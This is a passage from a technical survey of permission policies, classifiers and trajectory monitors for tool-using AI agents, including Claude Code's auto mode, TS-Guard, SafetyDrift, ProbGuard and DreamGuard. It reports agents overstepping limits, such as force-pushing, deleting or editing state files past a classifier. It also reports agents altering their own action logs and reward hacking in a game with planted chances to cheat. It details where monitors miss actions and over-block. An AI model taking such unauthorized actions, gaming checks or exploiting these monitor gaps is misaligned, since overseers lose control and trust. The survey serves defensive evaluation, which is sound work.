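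Policies also work poorly with very general tools. The arguments of `send_money` include the recipient and the amount, but the only argument of a tool that runs Python code is the code itself, and a simple condition can't determine what that code will do. The researchers switched off Toolathlon's Python tool for all agents and required Sapien to restrict which shell commands an agent could run. Coding agents depend on such tools, so the results may not carry over to them.

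### Policies prepared in advance

In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) object to writing policies while the user waits. They had a model write policies for the same functions several times, with its randomness setting at zero, and the results averaged only 0.76 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The structure was fairly stable (0.91), but the meaning varied much more (0.60). These scores measure inconsistency, not error, because two different policies can both be acceptable. Still, the inconsistency means that an agent may be allowed to do something one day and not the next, and that fixing one user's policy doesn't help anyone else.

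Their system, CSAgent, moves the writing to the time when developers build an application. For each function, a model predicts why users might want it and writes a separate policy for each of these intents. The developers can then review and correct the policies. For deleting a file, the published examples include:

| Predicted intent | Conditions for deletion |
|---|---|
| Clean up temporary files | The file is in a temporary folder and is old enough |
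| Remove a specific file | The user named the file, and the system doesn't need it |
| Organize files in bulk | The file is a confirmed duplicate or outdated, and a recent backup exists |

When a request arrives, a language model picks the matching intents from the list while the agent starts planning. Code then looks up the policy for each call and checks the policy's conditions against the request, the system's state and the call's arguments. If no intent matches or a condition fails, CSAgent asks the user or advises the agent to try another way. Some functions, such as a full system reset, always need the user's confirmation. CSAgent covers part of what Sapien leaves to a separate step.

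Gong and colleagues compared CSAgent with an agent that wrote and checked a policy before every action. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time with no protection, 4.8% with policies written during the task and 2.0% with CSAgent. CSAgent also added less delay than writing policies during the task, 48% compared with 104%. But under attack, the agent completed 53.8% of its original tasks without protection and only 35.5% with CSAgent. Many of the tasks relied on emails or web pages, which CSAgent treated as untrusted. In the test, a failed check ended the task, whereas in normal use the user could have approved the action.

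CSAgent blocked 99.36% of attacks across three benchmarks, according to the paper's headline figure. This figure comes from a geometric mean of the attack success rates, which gives a lot of weight to the benchmark with the lowest rate. The ordinary average of the rates is 1.1%, which would make the figure 98.9%. On two of the benchmarks, the first policies had gaps, and CSAgent blocked every attack after one round of revision. The revised policies were apparently tested on the same attacks, so the result shows that developers can repair the policies, but not how well the repaired policies would handle new attacks.

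These rates can't be compared with Sapien's. Gong and colleagues counted attacks that succeeded against a particular agent, and more than half of the AgentDojo attacks failed even without protection. Tiffany and colleagues counted attacks that a policy would permit if the agent did whatever the attacker wanted.

The two designs would also treat the refund differently. CSAgent's published policy for composing an email requires the user to have provided the recipient explicitly. A similar rule for payments would not be met if the user described the recipient only as "the person who sent me money last week", so CSAgent would ask the user. Developers could write a rule for refunds, since CSAgent's conditions can refer to the agent's earlier actions, but only if they had thought of refunds beforehand. Every intent they don't foresee means another question for the user. In the three benchmarks,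 applications had on average between 13 and 150 policies each.

Preparing policies in advance also leaves time to check them more thoroughly. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules from tool descriptions, records of harmless tasks and attacks that earlier rules had missed. The harmless tasks help identify rules that are too strict. Before a new set of rules takes effect, a solver, a program that tests logical statements, has to prove that it preserves fixed security properties. One is that content injected from an untrusted source can't trigger an outgoing network request. The proof covers only the properties someone has specified, so it can't show that the rules will allow what a particular user wants.

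## How do learned detectors judge an action in its context, and where do they err?

A learned detector judges each tool call when the agent proposes it, whereas even a policy written for a single request has to anticipate what the agent will do. Developers build these detectors in three main ways. They can give a general language model a written policy and ask whether the action complies with it, as Anthropic does in Claude Code's auto mode. They can fine-tune a smaller model, training it further on actions labeled safe or unsafe. Or they can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the agent's activations, the numbers its neural network computes.

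Auto mode is the main case here because Anthropic has published its decision procedure and error rates, and outside researchers have tested it.

### Which actions reach auto mode's classifier

Read-only calls, edits inside the project folder and calls that match a user's narrow allow rules skip the classifier, so it mainly reviews shell commands, web requests, external tool calls and changes to files outside the project.

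Anthropic exempts project edits because checking them would slow down routine coding and because developers can review them through version control, which records each saved version of a project. The exemption is safe only if an edit does no harm before someone reviews it, which is true of most source code but not of every file in a project folder.

### Block rules, exceptions and user intent

The classifier's prompt is a fixed template with slots for the trust boundary, the block rules and the exceptions. It includes an instruction to judge what an action would do, however harmless the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands, they count as one action.

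The default policy has more than twenty block rules, in four groups:

| Group | Examples of what the rules block |
|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Overwriting a repository's history, mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data outside |
| Degrade security | Turning off logging, installing login keys, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from an outside repository, searching credential stores for usable tokens |
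| Bypass review or affect others | Pushing directly to the main branch, deploying to production, changing jobs the agent didn't create |

If a block rule matches, the classifier checks the exceptions. These allow the agent, for example, to install a software package that the project's manifest already lists, or to push to the branch it is working on.

If no exception applies, the classifier checks what the user asked for. The user's message can override most block rules, but only if it specifically describes the action. "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them, and the classifier treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. Anything the agent decides on its own is unauthorized until the user approves it.

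Since March, Anthropic has added "hard denies", rules that no request can override, mainly to block sending code or secrets to outside parties. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. A false positive therefore usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present.

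### Two stages and their error rates

In the first stage, the classifier is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word answer. If the answer is "block", it reads the same record again in a second stage and reasons in writing before it decides. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

In March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported these results:

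| | False positives on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can correct the first stage's false positives but not its misses, and it can add misses of its own. The figures imply that the second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless calls that the first had flagged, but also 11% of the flagged overeager actions and 4% of the flagged leaks.

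The first stage alone would block harmless calls too often. At its false-positive rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 calls on average. At a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 calls.

The 17% miss rate is 9 misses out of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

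### Consent that doesn't cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but accepted something the user had said as permission for it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes proposed for review). The agent tried to force-push, which replaces the history of a branch, and the classifier treated the request as consent. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of one action earlier in the session as standing permission for similar actions.

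To authorize an action, a statement has to cover the action's target, its method and how far its effects reach. The classifier found a statement on the right subject but didn't check whether it covered these. Written reasoning may encourage this error by giving the model room to construct a justification. The rise in misses from 6.6% to 17% at the second stage fits that explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report which stage caused the misses it examined.

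Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the prompt, but every change did more harm than good. One likely reason is that people rarely name every step they want. Someone who asks an agent to clean up a pull request may well want it to combine several small commits into one, and updating the remote branch afterwards normally requires a force-push. A classifier that required explicit consent would block that force-push, while a more lenient one would let the agent overwrite history that another user wanted to keep.

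Explicit consent can mislead the classifier too. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unnecessary access agent defenses leave open, tested auto mode on a series of tool calls. Auto mode allowed every call when the instruction to make it was in the user's message. That is reasonable if users understand what they are asking for, but they may not know everything a command does.

Wu and colleagues describe two such cases. In one, a user asked the agent to deploy a project by running the program `./tool`, which also overwrote a source file. In the other, a user asked for a database migration, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both commands because each was exactly what the user had asked for, although neither user had asked for the damage.

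An attacker could exploit the same weakness. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, imagines a package whose instructions tell the agent to download "model files" before running the tests, using a program that steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, though he doesn't report trying the attack.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

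Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested whether auto mode can tell which of several similar targets a user has authorized the agent to change. They wrote 128 requests for four chores: deleting old code branches, canceling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how direct they were, how many targets they covered and whether they concerned test or production systems. A direct request named the job to cancel, while a vague one read "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

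Each simulated system contained authorized targets and similar ones belonging to another person or another ticket. A fixed rule used the ticket, the owner and the environment to determine which targets the user had authorized. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus judged whether each action affected only authorized targets. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

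| | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 actions the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The middle row is the most troubling because the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorized ones, so overall it did no better than blocking at random. The results varied by chore. Among the job cancellations it reviewed, the classifier blocked 15 of 30 unauthorized actions and 6 of 17 authorized ones. For service restarts, auto mode blocked 1 of 4 unauthorized actions and 13 of 40 authorized ones.

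Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacted to how risky an action looked instead of checking its target. When a request concerned production rather than test systems, the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. The classifier also tended to flag commands with many targets but rarely flagged the deletion of a single branch belonging to a colleague. This is partly because it doesn't receive tool results, such as a list showing who owns each job.

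A separate problem is that auto mode approves all edits in the project folder without review. When the agent couldn't find the command for canceling a job, it sometimes edited `jobs.json`, a file in that folder that recorded the state of the simulated system. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the classifier. Editing a local list wouldn't normally cancel a job on a real cluster, so the experiment probably overstates how often such an edit would work. But many companies keep configuration files in a project and have software apply any changes automatically.

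Auto mode made little difference to the final outcomes. The agent safely completed 32.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. Most of the improvement came from service restarts, where the rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% miss rate directly with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic used actions from its employees' real work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. They also treat "could use attention" as permission to cancel a job, while Anthropic instructs its classifier not to read vague remarks as permission. Some of the 22 false positives may therefore be cases of the classifier following its policy. Ji and colleagues used one agent model and ran each request once, so their results are better evidence of where auto mode fails than of how often it fails.

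### What has changed since March

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode in April, before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about repositories and added the hard denies. Anthropic's newer results are favorable but don't address the main error.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the researchers inserted the dangerous commands themselves. The testers' own requests presumably contained nothing resembling consent to these commands, so the classifier had little opportunity to misread them. The classifier did have one clear advantage over human reviewers, which was that its block rate stayed the same throughout a session. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

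Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting production data, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic's August article doesn't update the March figures for real overeager actions or false positives, so it's unclear whether misread consent has become less common.

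### Guard models trained on labeled actions

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a small model called TS-Guard to judge tool calls. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Before each call, TS-Guard receives the user's request, the trajectory so far and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis and then answers three questions:

- Is the user's request harmful?
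- Is the call connected to a prompt injection?
- Is the call safe, controversial or unsafe?

The researchers trained TS-Guard by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. With *e* wrong answers out of three, the reward was

R = 1 − e/3.

Rewarding all three answers led to fewer false positives than rewarding the safety rating alone. The training set contained 2,193 labeled steps.

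One of the test sets came from AgentDojo, which Mou and colleagues hadn't used in training. It had 868 safe calls and 352 unsafe ones. The rates below follow from the accuracy and recall they report:

| Model | Unsafe calls missed | Safe calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning | 1% | 78% |
| TS-Guard | 11% | 7% |

The prompted models often flagged harmless calls just because a prompt injection had appeared earlier in the record. Fine-tuning trained TS-Guard to check whether the call was connected to the injection. This removed most of the false positives, but TS-Guard missed more dangerous calls than either prompted model.

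A detector's training data has to suit its task. Qwen3Guard, a model fine-tuned to screen prompts and chatbot responses, caught only 1.7% of the unsafe calls in the same test. TS-Guard did even better on another benchmark, ASB, where its accuracy was 95% compared with 66% for GPT-4o, but it had been trained on other parts of ASB. GPT-4o is also an old model, so these results don't show that a fine-tuned detector would beat a current model with good instructions.

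A detector's effect also depends on what happens after it issues a warning. When a warning from TS-Guard ended the task, a GPT-4o agent under attack completed 20.8% of its AgentDojo tasks. When the agent instead received TS-Guard's analysis and could continue, it completed 42.8%. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time in both cases. In a test of a different agent on ASB, attacks succeeded 26% of the time when the agent received only the safety rating and 7% when it received the full analysis.

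### Fine-tuning or prompting?

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* compares the two approaches on a narrower problem. Its classifiers read a task description and choose which of 15 permissions the agent needs, such as reading a database or sending external email. They choose before the agent starts, so they don't judge individual calls.

The fine-tuned model was RoBERTa-large, a text classifier with 355 million parameters, trained on 500 invented tasks from a fictional company. The prompted model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which received a description of the permissions and six examples. Both then chose permissions for another 100 tasks:

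| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given at least one unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks denied at least one required permission | 21% | 11% |
| Average severity of unnecessary permissions | 0.63 | 1.12 |

The severity score counts three points for each unnecessary high-risk permission, two for medium risk and one for low risk. RoBERTa and Haiku scored almost the same, 0.881 and 0.886, on a standard measure that weights both kinds of error equally.

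Which model is better depends on how much harm each error does. An unnecessary permission gives a hijacked agent more to misuse, while a missing one interrupts the user or makes the task fail. RoBERTa is better when security matters more or when the system only logs its decisions and so can't interrupt anyone, while Haiku is better when most tasks have to run without interruption. Adjusting the confidence required to grant a permission didn't remove this trade-off. At its most permissive setting, RoBERTa granted everything required for 84% of tasks, while Haiku reached 90%. At their strictest settings, RoBERTa's severity score fell to 0.42 and Haiku's to 0.67.

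Practical differences may matter as much. RoBERTa can run on the company's own computers, so task descriptions can stay on the company's network. Its behavior stays the same until the company retrains it. Training took about 14 minutes on a modest graphics processor. Haiku needs no training set, but an update by its provider could change its decisions.

Neither model met the standard set before the experiment, which required precision of at least 0.90 and omitting needed permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks. The list of permissions was part of the problem. A single permission to read a database covered both harmless and sensitive records, so even a better classifier couldn't have allowed one without the other. At the recommended setting, that permission accounted for a quarter of RoBERTa's unnecessary grants.

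The test was also small and contained no attacks. All the tasks came from the same six departments as the training data, so RoBERTa might do worse on tasks from other departments.

### Reading the agent's activations

A probe doesn't depend on what the agent writes about its intentions. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studies a probe that detects signs of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing its task. The agents played ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores, with added opportunities to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished.

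The researchers fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. As the agent reasoned, software broke its activations into simpler features, and a small classifier used these to give each token a reward-hacking score between 0 and 1. The monitor summarized the scores for each step, for instance by their average and their trend near the end. It also summarized entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about its next token.

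The context variables included how much reasoning the agent could do, how far it was into the game, what type of action it had just taken and whether a chance to cheat was available. A logistic regression combined all of these:

p = σ(w · [z, c] + b).

Here *z* contains the internal signals, *c* contains the context variables, and *p* is the estimated probability that the next action will be bad. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

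The main measure was average precision, the precision of the monitor's flags averaged over different thresholds. Random guessing would have scored 0.53, because 53% of the actions were bad. The reward-hacking score alone improved on this by only 0.020, entropy alone by 0.102, and all the internal signals combined with context by 0.164.

When the monitor flagged the riskiest 20% of steps using only the reward-hacking score, about 52% of the flagged steps led to a bad action, no better than chance. With all the signals and context, about 81% did. But "bad" included invalid and counterproductive moves, so much of what the monitor predicted was poor play rather than dangerous behavior.

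Context didn't help in the same way with explicit cheating, which made up 184 of 7,322 actions. The reward-hacking score alone improved average precision by 0.109, and adding entropy raised the gain to 0.131. Combining all the internal signals with context gave a gain of 0.111.

A high reward-hacking score was also a poor guide to how often a model cheated. The version trained only on reward-hacking examples had the highest average score, 0.966, but explicitly cheated in just 1.9% of its actions. A version trained on an even mixture averaged 0.894 and cheated in 45% of its actions. The clearest results came from this one family of models in a game built to make cheating easy, and the benefit was less consistent in the Llama and Falcon models.

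## How can a monitor catch risk that builds up over many steps?

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize customer feedback and send the summary to the team. The agent reads customers' emails, saves details from them in a working file, and emails that file through an outside service. Each step seems reasonable on its own, because the agent had to read the emails, saving notes is routine, and the user asked for a message to the team. But the file contains raw customer records as well as the summary, so together the steps leak personal data. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), which gives this example, presents a monitor meant to predict such leaks before they happen.

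A monitor that checks each call separately would probably approve all three, because the email call doesn't show where the file's contents came from. The full trajectory does show this, but many monitors are less accurate on long records. A program can instead keep a short running summary. Sapien stores the results of earlier calls to check whether the next one is permitted, while SafetyDrift and similar monitors estimate where the trajectory is heading.

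A summary of the agent's earlier steps needs at least four kinds of information. The data the agent has already seen determines what a later message could leak. The access it has gained, such as the ability to run code or reach the network, determines how far the harm could spread. Requests the agent was refused earlier can show that it is now working around a limit. The summary should also include what can still be undone, because the monitor can wait while an email is only a draft.

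The agent must not be able to edit this summary. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, investigators found that about 20% of those agents had tried to alter the logs of their actions. Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, described the finding to The Indian Express.

### How SafetyDrift summarizes a trajectory

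SafetyDrift describes the agent's situation on three dimensions:

| Dimension | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Data exposure | None, public, internal, sensitive, credentials |
| Tool escalation | Read only, write files, run code, use the network |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible, partly reversible, irreversible |

The first two can only rise. Once an agent has read a password, its data exposure stays at "credentials" for the rest of the task. Reversibility takes the value of the latest action. The three dimensions have 60 possible combinations, and twelve rules, applied in order, assign each combination to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The customer feedback task would look like this:

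| Step | Data exposure | Tool escalation | Reversibility | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the emails | Sensitive | Read only | Fully reversible | Mild |
| Save the details | Sensitive | Write files | Fully reversible | Mild |
| Email the file | Sensitive | Use the network | Irreversible | Violated |

SafetyDrift then treats the sequence of risk levels as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. "Violated" is an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the chances by counting how often agents moved from one level to another in recorded trajectories.

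### A worked example

A smaller chain with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. It has two ordinary states, low risk and elevated risk, and two absorbing states, a violation and a finished task.

| Current state | Low next | Elevated next | Violation next | Finished next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Elevated | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Let *L* be the chance that an agent at low risk eventually commits a violation, and *E* the same chance for an agent at elevated risk. Each equals the average of the chances after the next step:

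L = 0.7L + 0.15E

E = 0.1L + 0.6E + 0.2

The finished state adds nothing, because an agent that has finished can't commit a violation. The first equation simplifies to L = 0.5E. Putting that into the second gives 0.35E = 0.2, so E is about 57% and L about 29%.

A monitor usually needs the chance of a violation within the next few steps, not the chance that one ever occurs. Applying the table five times gives an agent at low risk a 14% chance of a violation within five steps, and an agent at elevated risk a 48% chance. If the monitor intervenes when this chance exceeds 40%, it acts as soon as the agent reaches elevated risk, even if the step that took the agent there was harmless.

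SafetyDrift does the same calculation with its five levels. It uses separate probabilities for four kinds of task: research and communication, data handling, system administration, and code debugging. It calculates these probabilities in advance, so the monitor only has to look up the current level.

### What SafetyDrift detected

Dhodapkar and Pishori wrote 40 tasks, ten of each kind, and had Claude Sonnet carry them out in a simulated environment. This produced 357 trajectories with 2,947 steps. Fixed rules labeled 85% of the steps, and Claude Haiku labeled the rest. The researchers used 285 trajectories to estimate the probabilities and tested the monitor on the other 72, of which 38 contained a violation:

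| Monitor | Violating trajectories detected | False-positive rate | Delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of risky tool uses | 44.7% | 55.9% | Under 0.01 ms |
| Claude Haiku, current step only | 52.6% | 38.2% | 588 ms |
| Claude Haiku with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% | 646 ms |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% | Under 0.01 ms |

SafetyDrift missed 2 violating trajectories and flagged 4 harmless ones. On average, its warning came 3.7 steps before the violation. The delay in the table apparently leaves out the steps that the fixed rules can't classify, because those need a call to Claude Haiku.

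Part of the gap between the monitors may come from how the test counted detections. A violation requires network access, and the fixed list flags every use of a network tool, so the list should have caught nearly all violations. Dhodapkar and Pishori say it scored low because its flags often came too late. But a monitor that reviews calls before they run can still block the email at the last step.

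A more serious problem is that the kind of task almost determines the outcome. Violations occurred in all 100 research and communication trajectories and 80 of the 100 data-handling ones, but in only 4 of 90 for system administration and 2 of 67 for debugging. Across the full dataset, a monitor that ignored the agent's actions and simply flagged every research and communication or data-handling task would catch 180 of 186 violations (97%) and flag 20 of 171 harmless trajectories (12%). SafetyDrift's results are almost the same, so they provide little evidence that following the agent's steps helped. The other monitors in the comparison had no separate settings for each kind of task.

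### Does every unsupervised agent reach a violation?

Dhodapkar and Pishori write that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised, since the calculated chance is 100% from every level. They get this result because their model's chain has no finished state, so an agent can only end up in the "violated" state.

Removing the finished state from the invented example has the same effect. Suppose the remaining chances in each row are scaled up to total 1. An agent at low risk can now only stay there or move to elevated risk, so L equals E. The second equation becomes E = 0.11L + 0.67E + 0.22, which gives L = E = 1. The chance of an eventual violation has risen from 29% to 100%, although the agent behaves as before.

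The chance of a violation is 100% because every state has some path to a violation and no path to any other final state. The paper instead attributes the result to data exposure and tool escalation never being able to fall, but in the invented example risk can fall and the chance is still 100%.

The claim does not describe real tasks, because 171 of the 357 trajectories in the data ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori accept that agents normally finish and stop, and they base the monitor on the chance of a violation within a few steps. That estimate is probably also too high, because it assumes the agent will keep working for that many steps. In the invented example, leaving out the finished state raises the chance of a violation within five steps of an elevated-risk state from 48% to 61%.

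### When different situations share a state

SafetyDrift's summary leaves out facts that can change the verdict. It records that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email said. An agent that removed every customer's name before sending the email would end in the same "violated" state as one that attached the raw records. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the number of violations in communication tasks. The summary also omits who received the email and whether the user had authorized it, so sending a client their own contract could count as a violation.

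It doesn't record which action was irreversible either. Suppose an agent looks something up online, reads a customer record, and then permanently deletes a temporary file. Its data exposure is "sensitive", its tool escalation is still "use the network" from the first step, and its latest action is irreversible. Under the published rules, that combination is a violation, although no customer data has left the computer.

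Pooling data from different kinds of tasks can reverse the order of the risk levels. In the pooled data, agents at the mild level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the critical level. Mild states occurred disproportionately in communication tasks, where every trajectory ended in a violation. Calculating separate probabilities for each kind of task restores the expected order, but then the monitor has to identify the kind of task, and a request to repair a server and email the client about it would belong to two kinds.

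More detailed states would separate more of these cases, but would leave fewer examples for estimating each state's probabilities. The Markov assumption also discards information, because each prediction depends only on the latest level. When the researchers let the prediction depend on the two latest levels, accuracy at predicting the next level rose from 75.3% to 81.6%, but the monitor's detection and false-positive rates stayed the same.

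### ProbGuard and the cost of warning early

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) lets experts define the states for each setting. The experts choose yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether a household robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each possible combination of answers is an abstract state, and the experts mark the dangerous ones as unsafe, in this case the stove being on when the robot has been away for more than ten minutes.

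ProbGuard learns the chance of moving from state *i* to state *j* by counting:

P(i → j) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

Here n_ij is the number of times the agent made that move in recorded trajectories, n_i is the number of times it moved on from state *i*, and k_i is the number of states that could follow. Adding 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it doesn't appear in those trajectories.

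During a task, ProbGuard calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state and intervenes if that chance is below a threshold. In one example, the chance is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's instructions. The warning names the safety rule, the current state and the risky move, so the agent can turn off the stove before leaving. ProbGuard can also stop the agent instead.

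Wang and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recorded trajectories to learn the probabilities for each task. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures:

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Fall in unsafe runs | Fall in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | | |
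| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

At its strictest setting, ProbGuard's stop mode prevented nearly all the unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. At every threshold, it did only somewhat better than stopping runs at random, which would reduce unsafe runs and useful work by the same percentage. Warning the agent worked much better, probably because a mistaken warning doesn't end the task. Mou and colleagues found something similar when agents received TS-Guard's analysis and could continue.

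The second test used a driving simulator whose software contains no language model, so it is less relevant to agents that call tools, but it shows that earlier warnings can bring more false alarms. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, three of them by less than a second. At 0.5, it flagged 75% of safe drives. At 0.7, it gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but flagged every safe drive.

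REDriver, an earlier system that measures how close a car is to breaking a traffic rule, gave advance warning in all seven scenarios at its strictest setting but in only four at its loosest. Wang and colleagues don't give REDriver's false-positive rate, so it isn't clear whether REDriver or ProbGuard would warn earlier if both had the same rate. They report that ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens on the household tasks than AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules.

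ProbGuard's delay is small compared with a language model's thinking time. With results stored in advance, a check took 5 to 28 milliseconds for household tasks with up to 16 states, and about 100 milliseconds in the driving simulator.

The probabilities are uncertain. Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee would require at least 530 trajectories for household tasks and 185 for driving, far more than the 30 they used. Even with enough data, the guarantee would cover only sampling error. If the experts left out an important fact, such as whether anyone else is in the kitchen, more trajectories wouldn't correct the estimate.

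### DreamGuard's learned states

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces hand-written states with learned ones. A language model converts the user's request, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small neural network uses these to update a fixed-size summary of the trajectory. Before the action runs, the network predicts what the summary would be afterwards.

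DreamGuard calculates two scores from this prediction. One estimates whether the action would cause harm immediately, and the other whether the trajectory is heading toward harm. To train the second score, the researchers gave each step a target value. The target was 1 for the harmful step and the step before it, 0.51 for the step before that, 0.26 for the one before that, and 0 for all other steps.

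DreamGuard then chooses one of three responses:

- Block, if the immediate score is above its threshold.
- Hold, if a combination of the immediate score and the recent history of the second score is above a separate threshold.
- Pass, in all other cases.

A hold interrupts the agent when the evidence is weak or has built up gradually. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds by choosing what share of safe trajectories they were willing to interrupt.

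They trained DreamGuard only on SafetyDrift's trajectories and tested it on others from the same dataset. They then used it without any adjustment on AgentDojo, ASB and ASSE-Security, a collection that covers data leaks, misused credentials and prompt injection. The table compares it with whichever of six other monitors detected the most unsafe trajectories in each test:

| Test | DreamGuard: detected | DreamGuard: false positives | Best detection by another monitor | That monitor's false positives |
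|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 96.3% (TRACES) | 33.3% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 76.6% (AgentDoG-1.5) | 19.6% |
| ASB | 74.2% | 13.6% | 54.4% (PolicyGuard) | 1.9% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 85.1% (PolicyGuard) | 32.5% |

DreamGuard's false-positive rate was eight times as high on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift, and Lin and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds with data from each new setting. DreamGuard also gave fewer early warnings on unfamiliar tasks. It intervened before the harmful step in 96.3% of unsafe trajectories on SafetyDrift, by an average of 3.63 steps, but in only 34.8% on ASSE-Security.

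The SafetyDrift result is also weaker than it looks. All the detection and false-positive rates are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test contained only 27 unsafe and 27 safe trajectories, and that DreamGuard missed one unsafe trajectory and flagged one safe one. The dataset has many runs of the same 40 tasks, and the researchers apparently split the training and test data by run rather than by task, so DreamGuard may have trained on the tasks it was tested on. Because DreamGuard receives the user's request, it could also have learned which kinds of task usually end in a violation.

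There is better evidence that its summary of earlier steps is useful. When Lin and colleagues removed the summary and retrained the monitor, it detected every unsafe trajectory in ASSE-Security but also flagged 73.7% of the safe ones.

DreamGuard took an average of 25 milliseconds per call. GuardAgent and SafePred, which have a language model reason about each action, took 5 to 19 seconds. A monitor that slow would be hard to use on every call.

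In a live test, a GPT-5.1 agent worked through 100 cases from ASSE-Security with simulated tools. Of the 48 unsafe cases, 9 ended safely without a monitor, compared with 35 with DreamGuard and 32 with TS-Guard. The agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks with either monitor and 49 without one.

### An agent that tries another route

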